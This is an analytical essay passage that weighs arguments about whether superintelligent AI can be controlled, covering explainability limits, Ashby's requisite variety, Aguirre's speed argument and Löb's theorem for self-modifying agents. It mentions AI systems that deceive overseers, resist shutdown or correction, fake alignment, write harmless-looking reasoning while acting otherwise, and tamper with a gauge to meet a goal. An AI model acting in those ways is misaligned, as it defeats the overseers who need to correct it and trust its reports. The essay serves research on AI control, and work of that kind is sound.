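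Sometimes, however, a short explanation is completely accurate. Suppose a simpler system adds up points for the 100 facts and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. An applicant's debts and missed payments take 40 points off her total, and none of the other 98 facts can add more than 0.4 points. Together those 98 can add at most 39.2, so the system would have refused her whatever they were. "Your debts and missed payments were enough to rule you out" is then accurate and easy to understand. There may be no such explanation for an applicant who missed the threshold by one point. Finding one is also harder when the system is a neural network, because somebody has to show that the network would refuse the applicant for every possible combination of the other 98 facts. As with other checks on neural networks, this can be impractically slow in the worst case.

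Yampolskiy tries to make the argument rigorous by comparing explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file so that it can be restored exactly. There are 2^*N* strings of *N* bits, but only 2^*N* − 1 shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can give every string of *N* bits its own shorter code. He represents each decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a number, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the model itself.

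But a compressed file has to contain everything in the original. An explanation of one decision needs only the information relevant to that decision, as Yampolskiy himself says, and the explanation given to the loan applicant leaves out nearly all of the system. The counting argument also shows only that some strings cannot be shortened, not that the strings representing an AI's actual decisions are among them.

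Yampolskiy objects that an AI limited to decisions it can explain would not always make the best ones. He says that this might itself be unsafe and that developers should discourage the practice. His objection identifies a drawback of explainability but does not prove that explainability is impossible. A hospital might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate diagnostic program whose reasons its doctors can check.

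He also maps an AI's decisions onto mathematical conjectures, and explanations onto proofs. Since some true conjectures have no proof in a given formal system, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But he concedes that the mapping need not preserve the meaning of the decisions, and a mapping that doesn't preserve it proves nothing about whether they can be explained. One could just as well number the decisions and map decision *n* onto the statement "*n* = *n*", which always has a proof.

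### The pigeonhole argument

In another argument, Yampolskiy applies the pigeonhole principle to the limited size of the human mind. The principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole.

1. Every possible mind has a finite number of states, but there are infinitely many possible minds.
2. Some of them therefore have far more states than any human mind.
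3. A human mind cannot have a separate state for each state of such a mind.
4. Therefore no human can fully understand it.

Step 4 does not follow unless full understanding requires a separate mental state for each state of the thing understood. If a car's odometer had more digits than a human brain has atoms, nobody could remember most of its readings, but anyone could understand how it works. Each kilometer adds one, and a digit that passes 9 returns to 0 and raises the digit to its left by one.

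A better measure of what people can understand is the length of the shortest full description. In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, Chaitin argues that comprehension is compression, meaning that people understand many facts by deriving them from a few assumptions. He defines the complexity of something as the size of the smallest program that calculates it. By this measure the odometer is very simple, however many digits it has.

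This measure can repair the pigeonhole argument. Some systems have no complete description short enough for a person to learn in a lifetime, so nobody can hold everything about them in mind. A large language model with hundreds of billions of weights may be one of them. But this conclusion applies only to one person's unaided memory. A team of people with computers can store a much longer description and look up the part they need.

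A short description doesn't guarantee understanding either. The program for Rule 30 fits in a few lines, but nobody knows a shortcut for predicting its middle column. Yampolskiy quotes Hernández-Orallo and a colleague, who similarly distinguish the amount of information in something from the difficulty of understanding it.

Yampolskiy adds that some ideas may require more intelligence than any human has. He predicts that people could not understand a concept that required an IQ of 250, because nobody has scored that high, and thinks the real barrier may be much lower. As evidence that harder subjects demand more ability, he notes that students who want to study mathematics average 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, compared with 148 for history. These averages show that people differ in mathematical skill, but not that any idea is beyond everyone.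 Such ideas plausibly exist, though, and Yampolskiy's comparison of adults with small children strengthens the case. Parents who tell a child that a stork brings babies are giving a simple but false explanation, and a superintelligence might do the same with adults.

### Charlesworth's theorem

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem that the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth published in 2006. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, restates it without the word "understand", to make it clearer. The theorem concerns an agent A, which can be a person, a group or a machine, and a program S that tries to answer halting questions and may get any number of them wrong. According to the theorem, if A can prove enough about when S is right and wrong, A can also prove that there is a halting question which A answers correctly and S does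 not.

"Enough" has an exact meaning. A must give its proofs in a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, proves no false statements of arithmetic, and has some extra axioms about programs like S. Within this system, A must be able to:

- prove, for every program P, whether S gives a wrong answer about P;
- prove what S's answer about P is, whenever the system contains such a proof;
- prove that everything S outputs is an attempt to answer the question it received;
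- combine these results with the extra axioms in up to three further steps of logic.

The proof adapts the one for the halting problem. It uses a program S′ that does the opposite of whatever S answers about it, and runs forever if S never answers. By assumption, A can prove whether S gives a wrong answer about S′. If S does, A can also prove what the answer was and conclude that the opposite is true. If S does not, it must have given no answer, so A can conclude that S′ runs forever. In both cases A correctly answers a question that S does not.

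Now suppose that S accurately simulates A. The two give the same answers, so A cannot truthfully prove that it does better than S. A therefore cannot meet the theorem's conditions for S, which means that no agent can prove all of these things about an accurate simulation of itself. To derive a limit on self-understanding from this result, Charlesworth needs another premise, which he calls Knuth's Thesis after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Under this thesis, fully understanding something in the physical world requires, among other things, being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it.

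The theorem has an advantage over older attempts to apply Gödel's work to the human mind, which assumed that people reason without mistakes. Charlesworth's agent can be wrong about everything except S. But the conditions on what it must prove about S are extremely hard to meet. For example, anyone can completely understand, in the ordinary sense, a program that answers "halts" to every question. This program is wrong about exactly those programs that run forever, so proving for every P whether it is wrong would mean solving the halting problem. No computer can therefore meet the theorem's conditions for this program, and neither can any person whom a computer could simulate.

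The theorem does apply to a superintelligence that can settle every halting question humans can. Humans could not then prove, for every program, whether the superintelligence would be wrong about it. But understanding why it made a particular decision does not require a complete list of its mistakes. Yampolskiy says it is reasonable to conclude that a system which does not comprehend itself could not explain itself, but that is true only if "explain itself" means explaining everything. A person who cannot prove everything about their own mathematical abilities can still explain a particular decision, such as why they took an umbrella.

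Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, discusses a related result that applies to any person, finite group or machine. Either no Turing machine can accurately simulate the answers that the person, group or machine gives, or there is a particular halting question that the person, group or machine cannot answer correctly. If a simulation exists, one can use it to construct the question. So every AI that is a program has a halting question it cannot answer correctly, and so does humanity if a program could simulate it. Nothing in the theorem connects these questions to anything people would need to know to control an AI.

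### How much understanding control requires

Any of these results would show that control is impossible only if control requires complete understanding. Yampolskiy gives two reasons why safety depends on explanations. Engineers need them to find out why a system failed and prevent the next failure, and people who get used to accepting answers without them would not notice if the answers became wrong or manipulative. Both are good reasons to want explanations, but neither requires the explanations to be complete.

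How much explanation is enough depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to know whether an applicant's recorded ethnicity affected a loan decision can change that one entry, leave the other 99 as they are, and run the network again. This gives an exact answer for that applicant, even if nobody understands the network. Finding out whether the network used the applicant's address as a substitute for ethnicity would need another test.

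People can also rely on an answer when they can check a proof of it, even if no one can take in the whole proof. Yampolskiy lists "unsurveyability", the problem of proofs too long for a person to read through, among the obstacles to understanding an AI. The four color theorem, that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ, has such a proof. People could easily read the proofs published in 1879 and 1880, but both were wrong, and each stood for more than a decade before someone found the mistake. The first successful proof, in 1976, relied on a computer to check a very large number of cases, and mathematicians now have a proof that a program can check step by step.

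To use a proof in this way, people must understand exactly what it proves, and they must trust the checker. This works well for a claim about maps, but much less well for a claim about harm, because harm is hard to define precisely.

An AI's explanation may be dishonest if it is not a proof. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could design lies to suit a particular listener's beliefs and limitations. He is surprised that some researchers propose letting AIs give competing explanations to a human judge. An explanation can also be false without any intention to deceive. He cites experiments in which split-brain patients, who have had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres, made up reasons for what they had just done.

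The same problem affects language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is far shorter than a full record of the model's calculations, and an overseer who reads it may notice a plan to cheat. But it is useful only if it reflects what determines the model's behavior. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to produce harmless-looking text without changing what it does. Researchers have to test whether such text is reliable, because the limit on complete explanations does not settle the question. If a model's written reasoning attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's debts, for example, they can remove the debts from the application and see whether the model now approves the loan.

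Overseers may not need an explanation if they can limit the few variables that matter for safety, as with a medical pump that can never give more than 24 ml of a drug in a day. But such limits only protect against dangers that somebody has thought of.

### Options that people cannot conceive of

A superintelligence might have options that nobody has thought of or could think of. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that this would make it hard to instruct sensibly, even if it were willing to obey, because human concepts may fit its options badly or not at all. He largely sets aside the familiar worries that it might not want to follow instructions or might take them too literally.

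He cannot give a direct example, since any option he could describe would be one a human had thought of. Instead he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve them. The humans' instructions or limits differ from one memoir to the next.

| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Carry out familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never learn about disease, and colonies collapse when one spreads |
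| Maximize their own satisfaction, which comes from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to colonies in order to kill them |
| Study the world in their free time, but still help only with familiar tasks | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Give the ants information, but never act | They cannot explain infectious disease to an ant |
| Act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants can recognize | They lead infected ants away from the colony, but may not develop a fungicide |
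| Do anything that leaves anthills and ant life unchanged | They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants, who can never leave Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council argues over theories of what ants would want, and has some of them sent off at nearly the speed of light |

Conitzer finds none of these completely satisfactory. He doubts the question in the last memoir has an answer, because ants that could understand space travel would be very different from ants.

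This is a better argument about control than the one from Yampolskiy's definitions. It does not depend on 100% accuracy or complete understanding, which people rarely need. It identifies a specific way control could fail, which is that people could not tell the system what they wanted. It would matter even if researchers made AI obedient and honest. But it is an analogy, not a proof, and Conitzer does not claim that it covers every possible form of alignment.

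The memoirs also describe two different kinds of failure. The anteater farms leave the ants worse off than if there were no humans. When the humans stick to familiar tasks or may only give information, the ants die of a disease that would have killed them anyway, so they lose a possible benefit but the humans don't harm them. Likewise, if people could restrict a superintelligence to actions they understood, they might give up much of what it could do for them but still be safe from it. Conitzer accepts that people might settle for this, provided they acknowledge what they are giving up. He also points out that the restriction might not work, because humans who may only redirect ants could redirect them towards anteaters.

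Ants are also a poor model of humans because humans can learn new concepts from each other. Nobody in 1700 had the concept of an antibiotic, but a parent could have asked a doctor from the future to cure a child's infection without harming the child. That instruction would have covered antibiotics, and the doctor could have explained them afterwards. Instructions about familiar outcomes can therefore apply to unfamiliar methods. They give less guidance when an option would change the outcome in ways the speaker never considered, as when the humans must decide whether the ants would want to live in altered anthills on other planets.

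Whether people could learn enough to judge such options depends on how far a superintelligence would surpass them. Conitzer considers the possibility that its understanding would be just beyond what talented people could reach after a lifetime of study, perhaps with help from AI, so that people could still contribute usefully to decisions. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, noting that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. But he thinks a different danger is more realistic, which is that AI will greatly exceed humans only in some respects, such as speed or engineering skill. Such a system might do something disastrous that people could have understood, and Conitzer thinks existing work on alignment may help prevent this.

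## The argument that a controller must match what it controls

Even if people could follow a superintelligence's explanation of its plans, they would still need ways to respond to whatever it did. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety, a theorem in cybernetics about how many different responses a controller needs. A second theorem followed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Yampolskiy uses both theorems in his 2022 paper to argue that people cannot control a system they cannot model.

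### The law of requisite variety

The law compares the number of different disturbances that can affect a system with the number of responses available to its regulator, the person or device controlling it. Suppose the sun makes a greenhouse 0, 1, 2 or 3 °C warmer than the gardener wants. She can keep the window shut, or open it to cool the greenhouse by 2 °C. The table shows how far the temperature ends up from her target.

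| Warming by the sun | Window shut | Window open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 | −2 |
| 1 °C | +1 | −1 |
| 2 °C | +2 | 0 |
| 3 °C | +3 | +1 |

With two responses to four disturbances, the gardener cannot keep the temperature the same every day. At best, she can limit it to two temperatures, for example by opening the window only when the sun adds 2 or 3 °C. She would need four responses to hit her target every day.

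The general form of the law uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice among 2^*k* equally likely possibilities has an entropy of *k* bits. If D is the disturbance, R the response and Z the outcome, then

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

If all four amounts of warming are equally likely, H(D) is 2 bits. H(R) cannot exceed 1 bit, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the temperature remains.

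The inequality depends on different disturbances leading to different outcomes under any one response, as they do in each column of the table. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome can then work out the disturbance, so D cannot have more entropy than R and Z together. Some responses break this condition. For example, switching off a computer ends every computation in the same way, so this one response deals with any number of disturbances.

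The law also limits the number of different outcomes, not the number of bad ones. If the plants suffer only at 2 °C or more above the target, the gardener's two responses protect them every day.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby consider a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities. The state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome, and a regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z). Their proof has four steps.

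1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes gives two different responses to the same state, and that these lead to different outcomes.
2. Shifting some probability from one response to the other would make the more common outcome more common still. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal after all.
3. Therefore all the responses that an optimal regulator gives to a particular state lead to the same outcome, and it could use just one of them without changing H(Z).
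4. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function from states to responses, with exactly one response for each state.

In the theorem, "model" means only that function. In the greenhouse, it is a list that pairs 0 and 1 °C with a shut window and 2 and 3 °C with an open one, with nothing about how sunlight heats air. The function can even be constant. If switching a machine off always leads to the same outcome, a regulator that always switches it off is optimal, although it contains no information about the machine. A low-entropy outcome can also be a bad one, since an autopilot that crashed every plane would produce the same outcome every time.

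People often take Conant and Ashby's theorem to prove that any effective controller must contain a representation of the system it controls. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that more than 1,700 works cite their paper and that people dispute whether the paper proves what its title claims. Conant and Ashby concede that a regulator can be optimal without being a model of the system, though it will then be more complex than necessary.

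In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He says an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose a response, but need not do this internally. He also offers a modified theorem with a more general condition under which a regulator does need a model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a different result, in which the model is a way an observer can interpret a successful agent.

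### Applying the theorems to superintelligence

Yampolskiy quotes a summary of the theorem according to which every effective regulator must be a model of the system. He then argues that people cannot control superintelligent systems because they cannot model them. But the summary leaves out the theorem's narrow meaning of "model", which requires only that a controller distinguish the states that call for different responses.

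Sometimes a controller has to distinguish very few conditions in the system it controls. Suppose a computer with a terabyte of memory gets its power through a circuit breaker that trips when the current exceeds 20 amps. The memory holds 8 × 10^12 bits, so it has 2^(8 × 10^12) possible states, while the breaker has two. Yet the breaker protects the wiring whatever program is running, because it only has to detect whether the current is too high, which is one bit of information.

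The same breaker is useless against fraud. Suppose the computer makes 1,000 payments an hour, any of which may be fraudulent, and fraudulent payments draw no more current than honest ones. Someone who can only leave the computer on or off for the hour must allow all the payments or none. Blocking exactly the fraudulent ones would require 2^1000 possible responses, one for each possible set of fraudulent payments, and a way to identify them. A second program could provide both, but people would then have to trust that program.

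Whether the law is an obstacle to controlling a superintelligence therefore depends on what people need to prevent. If the danger is that it draws too much power, a simple device may be enough. If it can do harm through messages that look harmless, people have the same problem as with the payments. The LessWrong post *Requisite Variety* treats the state of an AI as the disturbance and the speed of human thought as the limit on responses. In one scenario, people think too slowly to keep up, even though the AI wants them to be in control. In another, the AI grows more complex but the variety people must handle each hour stays the same, because they need only a satisfactory system, not complete control of it.

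Yampolskiy also applies the law to the AI as a regulator of its own surroundings. He argues that the real world presents it with almost infinite possibilities, so it must be able to create new knowledge to respond safely. He adds that nobody can limit what it creates without taking away variety it needs. But a limit does that only if it forbids responses the AI needs. A pharmacy that removes one poison from its stock of 2,000 drugs loses something only if a patient needs the poison.

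The same part of his paper includes three other results from control theory, which are also weaker than his conclusion. One defines a system as controllable if a signal can move it into every possible configuration. Engineers often make a configuration unreachable on purpose, such as a microwave oven running with its door open.

Another result, by Touchette and Lloyd, is that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit beyond what it could achieve with no information. But the reduction that needs no information can be large. For example, a fence keeps sheep in a field without detecting where they are.

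The third is Ashby's observation that a regulator which responds only to errors can never be perfect, because it gets no information until an error occurs. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow whose brain makes its muscles and liver generate more heat only after its blood has cooled. But a cow in an icy wind usually reacts to the cold on its skin before its blood temperature changes, and they say that this kind of regulation can in principle be perfect. The distinction matters for AI because correcting a system after each mistake is not enough if one mistake could be irreversible. People would have to detect the causes of such a mistake in advance, which may be very difficult, but the result does not rule it out.

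### Whether greater intelligence brings control

Yampolskiy's conclusion that less intelligent agents "cannot permanently control more intelligent agents" goes beyond either theorem. He also argues that a mechanism for controlling a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, so people would first need a controlled super-superintelligence, and something to control that, and so on without end. This regress starts only if every controller has to be as intelligent as what it controls, and the circuit breaker shows that some do not.

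He says there is no evidence that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims it can. This lack of evidence may be a good reason not to build a superintelligence yet, but it does not show that control is impossible, since nobody has observed any form of control for an unlimited time.

History provides some support for the premise. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on LessWrong, uses historical analogies to argue that a smarter and better organized newcomer usually reshapes its surroundings to suit itself, in ways the original inhabitants cannot undo. But people who lost their land to invaders had not designed the invaders. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower new agents.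 He also questions whether intelligence best explains the control humans have over other species. Still, he thinks people should be extremely cautious about creating agents much more intelligent than themselves, just as chimpanzees should be careful about building humans.

Babies are an obvious candidate for a counterexample. A baby that cries at night gets an adult to get up, work out what is wrong and feed it. The baby therefore has some control under Brcic and Yampolskiy's weaker definition, in which control means influencing another system to reach the states one desires. But crying works only because the parents care about the baby, and the baby did not make them care. Parents also ignore its objections to things they think are important, such as vaccination. The example shows that a less capable party can do well if a more capable one wants it to, which is closer to alignment than to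 control. The arrangement also lasts only a few years, until the child can look after itself.

People who employ experts have more control than a baby does. A patient who cannot perform surgery can still refuse an operation, and a factory owner can dismiss engineers who know far more about the machines. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) whose interests may differ. The principal can be less intelligent than the agent, but needs some way to judge the results or to rely on others who can. Experts also have to compete with one another and obey the law. These safeguards might not work on a system that could outwit the courts and every rival expert together.

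*High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a harder case, credited to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to give advice. The child might hire someone honest, but would have trouble telling an honest candidate from a plausible fraud.

Unlike this child, AI developers can shape the candidates. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Baumann, who argues that people can choose an artificial agent's goals and internal structure, which an employer cannot do with an employee. Baumann admits that this freedom may be limited, since a more controllable design may perform worse. Everitt and Hutter, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, think controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape, but they hope designers can give it goals that leave it no reason to try.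 If they are right, the premise about intelligence is most convincing for systems that are already hostile.

### Aguirre's argument from speed and conflict

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that superintelligence would take power away from the people who built it, even if it were on their side. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. He distinguishes control from alignment and says that meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand the system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

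His main analogy is a human CEO who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of a rapidly growing company. A meeting that feels an hour long to the CEO takes the company 50 hours. Suppose the company makes 20 important decisions a day and the CEO used to approve all of them. The CEO can now approve only 20 of the 1,000 decisions the company makes in 50 days, so the staff must either wait or make the other 980 alone. The newsletter Import AI finds the analogy persuasive, and in its retelling the company ends up working around its CEO.

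This can happen even if the staff are loyal. The problem is requisite variety per unit of time, and Ashby had already said that a person's capacity to select the right response should be measured per second or per question. But the speed difference affects some of Aguirre's five requirements more than others. The table assumes that the system is 50 times as fast as its overseers and does not resist them.

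| Requirement | Effect of the difference in speed |
|---|---|
| Understanding | People can follow only summaries or a small sample |
| Changing goals | Still possible, but each change comes late |
| Boundaries | Little effect if automatic devices enforce them |
| Overriding decisions | Works only for decisions on which the system waits |
| Emergency shutdown | Takes one simple action, but perhaps too late |

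Boundaries hold up best because people can set them in advance. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes this kind of control from control in real time. For example, the CEO could have the bank reject any payment above a certain amount unless it has a signature. The staff would then have to wait for a signature before making large payments, however fast they worked.

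People also don't need to see everything to control an AI. Laurynas Adomaitis, in a blog post for the Swedish research institute RISE, says that control means having signals good enough to act on. He also describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents worked on a software product for two weeks with very little human involvement. When every intermediate result had to be perfect before the next step could begin, the agents became slow and got stuck in loops. They made progress only once they were allowed to produce imperfect work. Developers who insist on checking everything would be similarly slowed down.

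In his third argument, Aguirre expects competition and economic pressure to make people delegate more and more decisions, whatever controls are technically available. The AI researcher John Schulman expects something similar. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he says that companies run by AI might operate much faster than those run by humans. The newsletter Understanding AI instead predicts that AI will make tactical decisions, as self-driving cars already do, while generals and CEOs keep the strategic ones. One of its readers objects that this assumes AI will never be better at strategy than those leaders.

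The argument from conflict, unlike the previous one, concerns a system that resists control. Aguirre says that people would face a faster, more strategic and more capable opponent, and would lose regardless of the constraints it started under. He points to current AI systems that have deceived people, resisted shutdown or pretended to be aligned. These cases are reasons to expect resistance, but a system that resists can still lose because of its initial constraints. The best chess program, left with only a king, loses to a player who has a king and a queen and knows the standard method of checkmate. Chess has fixed rules, though, and the program cannot persuade its opponent to give up the queen. A superintelligence might find ways around its constraints that nobody had considered, so people would need much better reasons to trust those constraints than a chess player needs.

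Aguirre's claims vary in strength. He calls superintelligence "fundamentally uncontrollable" on the current path, and says that differences in speed and complexity make control "either impossible or meaningless" even if the system is perfectly aligned. Elsewhere he calls control "tenuous at best". In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he says both that people cannot reliably achieve control and that it is "extremely difficult, if not impossible". He concedes in *Control Inversion* that people might in theory reach controlled superintelligence by using formally verified systems and expanding the systems' capabilities gradually, with extreme care. He thinks developers would have to reverse nearly all of their current priorities to do this. If such a route exists, control is possible in principle, and his argument is a forecast that developers will not take it.

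## The argument from self-modification and self-proof

Some of the strongest claims of uncontrollability concern an AI that rewrites its own program. A superintelligence might revise itself thousands of times, with each version designing the next and no human reading the code. It would have to remain safe through every revision. Each version could try to prove that the next is safe before switching it on, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the simplest way of doing this.

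### Whether a system would keep its goals

A system that judges each revision by its current goals has a reason to reject any revision that would change them. For the same reason, parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children. This stability is desirable only if the goals are good, because the system would also have a reason to resist people who tried to correct bad ones.

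A system may also try to keep its goals and fail. A revision may contain a bug, or the goal may come to refer to something else as the system's model of the world changes. Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is to keep the water level below the top of the wall. After a revision, "water level" might refer to the reading on a gauge, and the program could then meet its goal by tampering with the gauge.

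In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says a proof that an AI's goals cannot be kept stable would have to cover the AI's ability to modify itself many times with knowable stability and a low total probability of failure. It would also have to cover the programmers' ability to tie the AI's decisions, equally reliably, to the consequences they intended, even as its model of the world changes. A proof that certainty is unattainable would not be enough, because Yudkowsky asks only for a low probability of failure.

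### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal system with mechanically listable axioms and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one example. People who rely on T believe that whatever it proves is true. Löb showed that T can prove very little of this about itself. With □P standing for "T proves P", the theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

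In other words, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P anyway. The proof below uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true" but does not prove P.
2. Add "P is false" to T as an axiom and call the new system T*. T* is consistent, since a contradiction in it would give T a proof of P.
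3. T* proves that T does not prove P, because P would then be true.
4. T* can also prove that it would be inconsistent only if T proved P. It therefore proves its own consistency.
5. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so T must prove P after all.

For example, unless T can prove Goldbach's conjecture, it cannot prove that the conjecture is true if T proves it. If somebody produces a T-proof, T can verify each step and derive the conjecture, so the limit applies to trusting proofs that nobody has seen yet.

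### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) applies the theorem to agents that build other agents. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose the dam's program, A, takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, meaning that it keeps the water below the top of the wall. A considers replacing itself with B, which follows the same rule and also uses T but finds proofs faster. A might reason as follows.

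1. B takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.
2. So for every action B takes, T proves that the action is safe.
3. Therefore every action B takes is safe.

A can establish the first two steps by reading B's code. For the third, it has to prove, for every action B might take, that if T proves the action is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it can prove safe directly. A would therefore have to find those proofs itself, even though B is meant to find proofs that A could not. The same reasoning stops A from approving an exact copy of itself.

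### Three questions about a successor

Yampolskiy includes this obstacle in his evidence that AI is uncontrollable. He quotes a warning that Löb's theorem "may make it impossible for an AI to prove safety properties about itself" or about a new generation of AI, and that one bug would cancel any guarantee, even a bug introduced by a hardware fault after the design was complete. He also argues that nobody could know whether a self-modifying intelligence greater than ours would keep enforcing the values people gave it. Brcic and Yampolskiy list Löb's theorem as a proven result about unverifiability.

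However, whether an agent can prove its successor safe, whether outsiders can, and whether the successor is safe are separate questions, and they have different answers in the dam example. Suppose that T consists of Peano arithmetic and an accurate description of the dam, and that the hardware works.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can A prove that B is safe? | Not from the fact that B uses T |
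| Can outsiders prove that B is safe? | Yes, if they use a stronger system than T |
| Is B safe? | Yes |

The outsiders can use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that all the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. From these axioms and the description of the dam, they can show that any program which acts only on T-proofs is safe. The proof also covers every later version, as long as each one keeps the rule.

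The engineers could also change what A has to prove. They could let it switch on any program that it can prove will act only on T-proofs and will apply the same test to its own successors. A can prove this about B by reading B's code, and Löb's theorem does not prevent it from doing so. However, no version can ever adopt a stronger proof system. A would also be following an exception that it cannot prove is justified, and that exception would not help it judge kinds of revision that the engineers had not foreseen.

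The outsiders' proof may be much harder to find for a real AI. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can carry a safety check across a system's changes to itself, but his theorem concerns arbitrary changes, and the engineers here allow only one kind. Jilk, whom Yampolskiy quotes, raises a more practical objection. He doubts that people could verify a general AI by hand, partly because they would have to repeat the proof for every version of the code. Keeping one small proof checker unchanged would avoid most of this work, but only if no version could bypass the checker. A proof about the dam would also be worthless if more rain fell than the proof assumed.

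Even if T could prove that all its own proofs were correct, that proof would not be reassuring. By Löb's theorem, T could then prove every statement, including that it is safe to leave the gates shut during a flood, so T would be inconsistent.

### Descending proof systems

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Start with a system T₀ whose theorems are true. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P is true" for each statement P, and build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 revisions, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor in this way.

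Designers could start with a larger number. A program that had rewritten itself a million times a second since the Big Bang would have used fewer than 10²⁴ steps, so one that started at 10³⁰ would never run out in practice. But every successor has a slightly weaker proof system than its predecessor, so no agent can approve a successor with an equally strong system, or adopt a stronger one that it discovers later.

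Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe technical methods that avoid this descent. They say these methods only partly resolve the puzzle, and that how a self-modifying agent should make decisions under uncertainty is still an open problem. The agents they describe prove that their actions will achieve a goal, whereas a real system has to act on evidence that might mislead it.

Too much self-trust can also cause failures. In what Yudkowsky calls the procrastination paradox, a program has to press a button at some point, no matter when. If it can prove that its successor will get the button pressed, it can leave the job to the successor. If every successor reasons the same way, no version ever presses the button. A way around Löb's theorem therefore has to let an agent trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that it can put off its task forever.

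### Trust in degrees

People trust their own future judgment without proving it infallible, and an AI might do the same by using probabilities. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano and colleagues (2013) proved that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, provided it is allowed an arbitrarily small uncertainty about their exact values. They proved that such an assignment exists but did not give a program that computes it.

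Scott Garrabrant and colleagues did give a program, in *Logical Induction* (2016), that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities as it runs. The method resembles a market in which traders buy and sell bets on mathematical statements, and the price of a bet is the statement's probability. The prices must be set so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. A trader could exploit any mistakes it could predict, so the program has to correct any mistake that follows a pattern.

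Several results about self-trust follow from this condition. The program comes to give a probability close to 1 to the claim that its axioms lead to no contradiction in proofs up to a given length, even if the limit grows very quickly. It also learns to trust its later probabilities. Roughly, for a statement X and a probability *p*,

P_now(X, given that P_later(X) is above *p*) is at least about *p*.

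So if the program learned that it would later consider X more than 90% likely, it would now consider X at least about 90% likely. This resembles the step that A could not take in the dam example, but with a high probability instead of a proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a reasoner can trust its future beliefs despite Löb's theorem, but they do not show that an AI would keep its goals. Their program only forms beliefs, mainly about mathematics, so somebody would still have to connect them to goals and actions. The later self that it trusts is the same program after more computation, whereas a self-modifying AI might replace its whole method of reasoning. The program is also far too slow to use, and the results describe its long-run behavior without giving a useful limit on how long it needs to become reliable.

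Existing self-modifying systems change themselves without relying on proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code and favor changes that lead to higher scores on software engineering benchmarks. Löb's theorem does not obstruct these agents, because they never try to prove that a change is good. But Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. A score therefore may not show how well an agent's successors will write software, and it does not measure their safety.

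### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

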